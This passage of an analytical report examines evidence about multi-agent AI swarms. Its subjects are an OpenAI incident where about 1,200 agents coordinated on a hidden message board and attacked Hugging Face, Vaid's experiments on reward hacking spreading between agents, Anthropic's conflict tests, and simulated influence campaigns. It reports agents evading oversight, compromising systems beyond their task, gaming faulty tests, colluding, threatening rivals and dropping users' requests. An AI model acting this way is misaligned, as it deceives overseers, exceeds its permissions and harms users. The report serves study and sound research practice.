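The main model had more exposure to this than most models. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate, and an earlier message board existed on the same internal store during that training. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

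This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI put it together after the event and qualifies its main steps with "believes" and "likely". A direct test would be to give the same tasks to an otherwise identical model that had never practised with the tool. The 95% share of agents running on the main model can't replace that test, because it may just reflect how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

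Similar behaviour elsewhere is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026) describes about 18,000 posts on the public internet by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Many of the posts were on a small German wiki. The agents were sharing answers to web-search tasks, and the researchers think they were separate from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the behaviour is not specific to ExploitGym.

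The coordination doesn't seem specific to OpenAI either. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Anderson says Anthropic probably trains its models with subagents too, so this case doesn't rule out such training as the cause.

#### What was new on the board

Training and emergence are hard to separate here because the trained habit seems to have started with agents interacting. In training, agents sometimes left notes in shared storage, often as memory aids for themselves. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file left a note asking for it, and the next day others began to find such notes and add their own. The coordination that emerged in May may have become a trained habit by July.

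The July agents could not have copied the old board, because OpenAI had replaced the store with an empty one on 6 July. They also used a different method to post messages. They probably already had a tendency to look for other agents, and then worked out the details again.

| Behaviour | Most likely source | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a way round the task | The set-up and training for persistence | Unsolved tasks dominated the board |
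| Using shared storage to contact other agents | Training | Agents had done this in training and earned rewards |
| Accepting assignments and helping strangers | Probably training | OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate |
| Who led, which conventions caught on, and when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face | Interaction on the board | Agents changed course after reading posts and copied one another's mailboxes |

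Only the last row is clearly emergent coordination, and even there the agents drew on what the models had already learned. Inboxes, vetoes and signatures are familiar human inventions. Searching Hugging Face wasn't entirely new either, since agents had looked there for a missing file during training in May. Interaction added a particular organisation, with its own coordinators, conventions and shared target. Similarly, agents in the naming game already tended to match each other, but they had to interact to settle on a letter.

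In *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats tried to reproduce the behaviour by putting five GPT-5.6 agents in a shared folder. The agents quickly noticed one another, but the prompt had told them to read the files there and leave "observations, questions, or useful updates", so the experiment didn't test whether agents coordinate unprompted. A closer rerun would give agents unrelated tasks, some of them impossible, without mentioning other agents or notes.

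### Newport's correction and the word "swarm"

The computer scientist Cal Newport at first saw little in the incident that deserved to be called a "swarm". In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) explains that an agent's prompt grows as results come in. To keep it uncluttered, the agent can pass one step to a second loop that starts with a clean prompt. He writes that a swarm is "probably better described as a prompt management strategy".

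That fairly describes an orchestrator with subagents, but not the agents in this incident. On 1 September, after readers had objected, Newport added a correction, accepting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops with little or no orchestration within each. Newport also noted that the model was reportedly tuned towards cooperation, which might have made the communication "somewhat expected". Newport's original mistake was easy to make. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls that before the investigation she wondered whether several subagents had come from one agent, and that she then found 1,200 "completely separate agents".

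Readers replying to Newport's post argued about the word "emergent". One asked why anyone would use it for collaboration in a model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate. Another answered that passing tasks to subagents is different from hundreds of agents with distinct goals organising themselves without a manager. The agents' willingness to collaborate probably did come from training, but training with subagents doesn't determine who will take charge when nobody has appointed an orchestrator. The second reader is therefore right that this kind of organisation is different, although some agents did become managers.

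Newport's other main objection still holds after the correction. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour, and models have learned from many stories about AI running amok. This is a good reason to be cautious about claims that the agents were altruistic, because most of the evidence for their motives is their written reasoning. It weakens the case for coordination much less, because that case also rests on messages, files and changes in what the agents did.

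*I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) suggests that such agents may be forming "tribes, not swarms". *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) keeps the comparison with insects, pointing to termites a few millimetres long that build nests six or seven metres high. Ananthaswamy uses the word "emergence" with caution, and the comparison is limited because each agent can plan a project. "Swarm" is accurate as a name for many agents working at once in a shared setting, and it doesn't imply much else.

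Dwarkesh Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast makes a much larger claim, describing three "secret AI civilizations" that arose one after another between May and July. They were not completely secret, because an OpenAI team saw some of the message-board activity in late May, and staff responding to a security alert identified an improvised board on 27 June. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, and the leaders handling incidents didn't grasp the board's significance.

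Calling them successive civilizations also obscures the two ways behaviour passed from one group to the next. The May agents could influence the July agents only through training, because OpenAI had emptied the store in between. After 13 July, later agents found the old board and began signing messages as the earlier agents had. Some of these later agents ran on a different model and reused material left in the store. Emptying the store again would have prevented agents from picking up behaviour from what earlier agents had left there, but it had not prevented influence through training, since agents were posting messages again two days after OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July.

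## Decide how far the result carries

About 1,200 agents shared OpenAI's message board in July 2026. If the first few posts had been different, many later ones would have been too. The incident is therefore closer to one observation of how such a group behaves than to 1,200 observations.

The easiest way to judge how far a result carries is to ask, in steps, whether it would hold in another run of the same demonstration, with another model, in another set-up and finally in ordinary use. There is usually less evidence at each step.

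### Count runs before agents

Suppose a demonstrator wants to know how often agents of some kind turn to theft, and watches n of them in one simulated town. Call the correlation between any two agents' behaviour ρ. It is 0 if one agent's choice gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always do the same thing. The average over the town then has 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance it would have if the agents were independent. The town therefore provides as much information as this number of independent agents:

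n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call this the effective sample size. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Agents in one run | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Adding agents soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 agents in one town provide slightly less evidence than ten agents who are each in a separate town.

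A single run isn't enough to estimate the correlation, because all its agents shared whatever might have gone differently in another run. Estimating it takes several runs, whose averages can be checked for more variation than independent agents would produce. The formula also assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, which is rarely true, so it gives a rough idea of the problem rather than a precise correction.

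Some outcomes, such as a town's collapse, happen to the whole group, so each run counts as one observation however many agents live there. As noted earlier, one collapse in one run is compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Emergence World published one run of each town, so that range applies to each extinction it reported.

A small number of runs without a failure also doesn't show that failures are rare. If a town collapsed in 14% of runs, 20 runs would still pass without a collapse about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty clean runs therefore rule out only collapse rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs.

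Doing 300 runs of fifteen days each would be extremely expensive. But many questions about swarms concern a single decision, such as whether an agent copies its neighbour, and an experimenter can repeat that decision cheaply.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this for reward hacking, passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report that the test was faulty.

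In many of the 17 experiments, Vaid showed a new agent a record of teammates' work instead of letting a team run freely. The record included a real cheat from an early experiment with live teams, and Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time. Because the teammates in the record were no longer active, one agent's choice could not affect the next agent's, so each agent was in effect a separate short run.

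Vaid also wrote a protocol before each experiment that fixed the sample size, the main outcome and a range of predicted results. This makes it much harder to run many variations and report only the most dramatic one.

These are the main results for one model, gpt-5.6-luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
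|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the automated check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| The same cheat without a label, with the same warning | 20% |

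The jump from 4% to 94% is far too large to be due to chance, and the experiments with planted records confirm that seeing the cheat caused it. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record labeled it as rejected.

#### What started the cheating

Vaid describes the cheating as spontaneous because 33% of agents in live teams cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. A follow-up traced this to one sentence in which teams were told that a submission would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

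Much of the first-round cheating was prompted, as this report uses the term, even though the same instructions forbade it. The result is still realistic, because real software projects often accept code because it passes automated tests, and agents may well know that. But the 33% applies only to teams that are told how code gets accepted.

#### How much 20,000 agents add

The study's total of 20,111 agents is less impressive than it sounds. Vaid counts an agent again in every round. Counting each agent once in the two experiments that report separate totals would reduce the figure to about 12,400. One model accounts for 16,129 of the original total, and nearly half of that total, 9,167, comes from 12 networks.

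Each network had 256 agents, and each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on one programming problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

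On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, a result the study's abstract leaves out. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem.

The 30% is based on 764 agents, or four networks of 191 live agents each. If the correlation within a network were only 0.1, those 764 agents would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. That is enough to show that cheating can spread, but not to compare network shapes. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in tightly clustered ones, a difference that Vaid says the design had little power to detect.

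#### Other models and other tasks

Vaid repeated the central comparison with other models. A single accepted cheat in the record had these effects:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next version or for the company's other models. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

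The cheating seems to have carried over to new tasks mainly because the earlier exchange was still in the agent's context. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The study is strong evidence about what agents do after a cheat appears, but much weaker evidence about how often a cheat would appear in a working software team.

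### Three agents with conflicting orders

Vaid repeated a decision by one agent, while Anthropic repeated a whole group's run 120 times per model. In that test, mentioned earlier, three copies of a model had to rewrite one program in three languages. No agent knew at first that the others existed, and each run lasted up to four hours.

Anthropic sorted the runs by whether the conflict ended by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up), or by a truce that everyone accepted, though some conflicts never ended.

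With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and both Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The agents in a run affect one another, so the sample is 120 runs per model, not 360 agents. That is still enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between the models. The 95% interval for the share of Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce is about 94% to nearly 100%, while fewer than half of the two older models' runs can have ended that way.

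Even a precise percentage depends on what the experimenters counted. Anthropic counted some Mythos 5 runs as truces even though one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so a truce in 98% of runs doesn't mean that 98% were peaceful throughout. A truce also may not be good for the users. In several runs the agents held a contest to choose a language, and in the case Anthropic describes, the losers abandoned what their own users had asked for.

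The 120 runs show what these models do in this situation. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen with five agents, a mixture of companies' models, or a disagreement over something other than a programming language. Anthropic reports that a behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the test, so the conflict isn't purely artificial, but it doesn't report how often such conflicts occur in deployment.

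Retraining can also make a result out of date. Anderson describes Claude agents lying, forming cartels and threatening rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the model run businesses and resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A demonstration with an unnamed or retired model is therefore hard to apply to models now in use.

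### The same model in a different harness

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs in the production ChatGPT harness with its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede the user's messages. In preliminary experiments with the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall below 1% of the rate with the lighter, more generic kind of prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

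This is a good reason not to treat the July incident as a forecast of what ChatGPT will do for its users. Production systems also have safeguards that the July agents lacked, including software that blocks dangerous hacking requests and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it checked.

If switching to the production harness and prompt can reduce bad behaviour 100-fold, removing them can increase it by as much. Good behaviour in ChatGPT therefore provides little assurance about how the same model will behave in a research laboratory, or in a product whose developer writes a different prompt. Use without the production set-up is realistic, since OpenAI's own researchers were using the model that way in July.

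Behavior that is rare in a single agent can also be likely to occur somewhere in a swarm. OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the rates, but if 30% of agents compromised a system under the test prompt and 0.3% did so in production, someone running one agent would probably never see it. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance of at least one doing it would be 1 − 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or about 97%. If that agent could then post its method where the others would find it, Vaid's results suggest that some would copy it.

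The 100-fold figure has other gaps. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. It doesn't name the model it tested. The comparison may not include the internal model behind most of the incident, which OpenAI had stopped running by 25 July. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. A better test would try each harness with each prompt, report the rate for each combination, and then repeat the comparison with agents that can reach one another.

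Smaller changes to a set-up can reverse a result. In a study summarised by Science to Startup, agents competed for a shared resource. When it was scarce, using a greater variety of models and letting agents learn from experience made the system overload more often. When it was plentiful, the same two changes brought overloads close to zero. Someone who tested only one level of supply could honestly have reported that the changes help or that they harm, depending on the level.

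A test described as simulated can still have effects outside the simulation. OpenAI reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents told to attack simulated networks went beyond the permitted scope. Anderson describes how Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project during the institute's testing.

### From a simulated influence campaign to a real one

The largest claims about swarms usually concern ordinary use, where controlled evidence is hardest to get. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns that swarms of agents could run political influence campaigns on social media. These swarms would keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human oversight.

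Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm could make one view appear popular in many unconnected communities. They are careful to describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts, moderate accounts and make money. Each step of the warning is worth testing.

#### What the simulation measured

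*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a campaign on a platform modelled on X. Ten campaign agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users, half of them sympathetic and half opposed. The users were also agents, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. All 50 ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

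The campaign agents worked under three conditions. In one, they knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also proposed strategies every five steps, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a plan. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 steps each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
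| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who their teammates are produces nearly as much coordination as joint planning, even without explicit guidelines. But in their appendix, they describe the prompt that names the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If so, the agents were also instructed to work together, and the increase in coordination was prompted behaviour. A rerun with a prompt that lists the teammates' names but doesn't mention coordination would show whether the names alone produce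 the increase.

Orlando and colleagues' statistics have the problem described at the start of this section. They report p-values below 0.001 for several differences, including the one between similarities of 0.89 and 0.90. They got these by treating individual comments, pairs of posts or pairs of agents as separate observations, although all of them came from three runs per condition. If they had counted each run as one observation, their rank test could not have given a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however clear the difference. They apply this reasoning to their network measures, which they do not test for significance because they have only three data points per condition.

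The rise in re-shares from 0.75 to 1.19 may still be real. It is worth testing with 20 or 30 runs, and with ordinary users running on different models from the campaign's.

#### What a real campaign adds

Campaign agents made up a fifth of the simulated population, and half of each agent's feed came from random accounts it did not follow. Ordinary users were therefore very likely to see the campaign. On a real platform, a campaign competes with millions of accounts for attention, and the platform may detect and remove it.

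These agents would probably struggle to avoid detection. Their posts had a similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users, and they were about three times as likely to re-share the same content. Better coordination made both gaps larger. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about swarms that can vary their content and rhythm enough to avoid this kind of detection, and the simulation doesn't demonstrate that ability.

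The audience is even less realistic. A Llama agent that re-shares a hashtag can't vote, has no friends outside the simulation and has no reason to lose interest in politics. Orlando and colleagues measured how a message spread among agents, not whether opinions changed, and they note that using the hashtag doesn't necessarily mean endorsing the campaign.

#### What field evidence exists

The best measurement Schroeder and colleagues cite of a real campaign's effect predates language-model agents. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used accounts run by people to spread political messages on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the operation had aims other than persuasion, and that agents could remove the constraints that cost and speed placed on it.

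More recent evidence shows that people are using AI for political manipulation. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. Language models have also changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments. None of these cases involved a swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it, so they don't show how a swarm would affect an election.

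Criminals and spies have used groups of agents in other ways. Anderson recounts an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks for subagents. This shows that attackers will use many agents at once, but not that agents can persuade voters, which is a different skill and depends on how people react.

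The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because a successful swarm would be hard to recognise. The evidence so far is enough to justify preparing for AI influence campaigns, and work like Orlando's could usefully help test detection systems against simulated swarms, as Schroeder and colleagues propose. But the evidence is not enough to estimate how many votes a swarm could change. To do that, researchers would need to study a campaign whose accounts a platform had confirmed were run by AI, and compare people who saw it with similar people who did not.

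### A one-page reporting standard

Most of the problems in this section would be obvious if demonstrators reported the same few facts each time. The one-page form below lists those facts, and the right-hand column gives them for Vaid's network experiment, which was reported in enough detail to complete every line.

A demonstrator should fill out the form separately for each headline claim, because a project may have good evidence for one claim and almost none for another. "Not tested" is an acceptable answer on any line, as long as the headline claim doesn't depend on that line.

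| Item | What to report | Example: Vaid's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, stating whether it concerns this run, repeated runs, the effect of interaction, an advantage over separate agents, or ordinary use | Seeing a neighbour cheat makes an agent more likely to cheat |
| Runs | How many started, finished and counted | 12 networks counted |
| Agents | How many per run, counting each once and leaving out planted ones | 191 live agents per network, 2,292 in all |
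| Model | Exact version and settings, for every agent | gpt-5.6-luna, medium reasoning effort |
| Supplied by people | Prompts, roles, rules, planted agents and interventions during the run | A rule against cheating; one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents per network |
| Outcome | What counted as the behaviour, and who or what judged it | Code written to pass the faulty test; software flagged it and language models confirmed it |
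| Comparison | The baseline or ablation, and whether budgets matched | Large teams with an empty record, where 2 of 159 agents cheated |
| Results | Every condition, including those where nothing happened | On one problem, 30% cheated after four rounds, or 12% with warnings; on the other, nobody did |
| Uncertainty | An interval or spread calculated across runs, not across agents | Four networks behind each of those percentages |
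| Variation | Which models, tasks and set-ups changed, and which stayed the same | Two problems, two network shapes, with and without warnings; one model |
| Distance from use | Permissions, safeguards, people and stakes that differ from ordinary use | Private copies of short programming problems, with no human reviewer |
| Records | Where to find prompts, code and full logs, including failed runs | Vaid plans to release protocols, code and results for each agent when the article is published |
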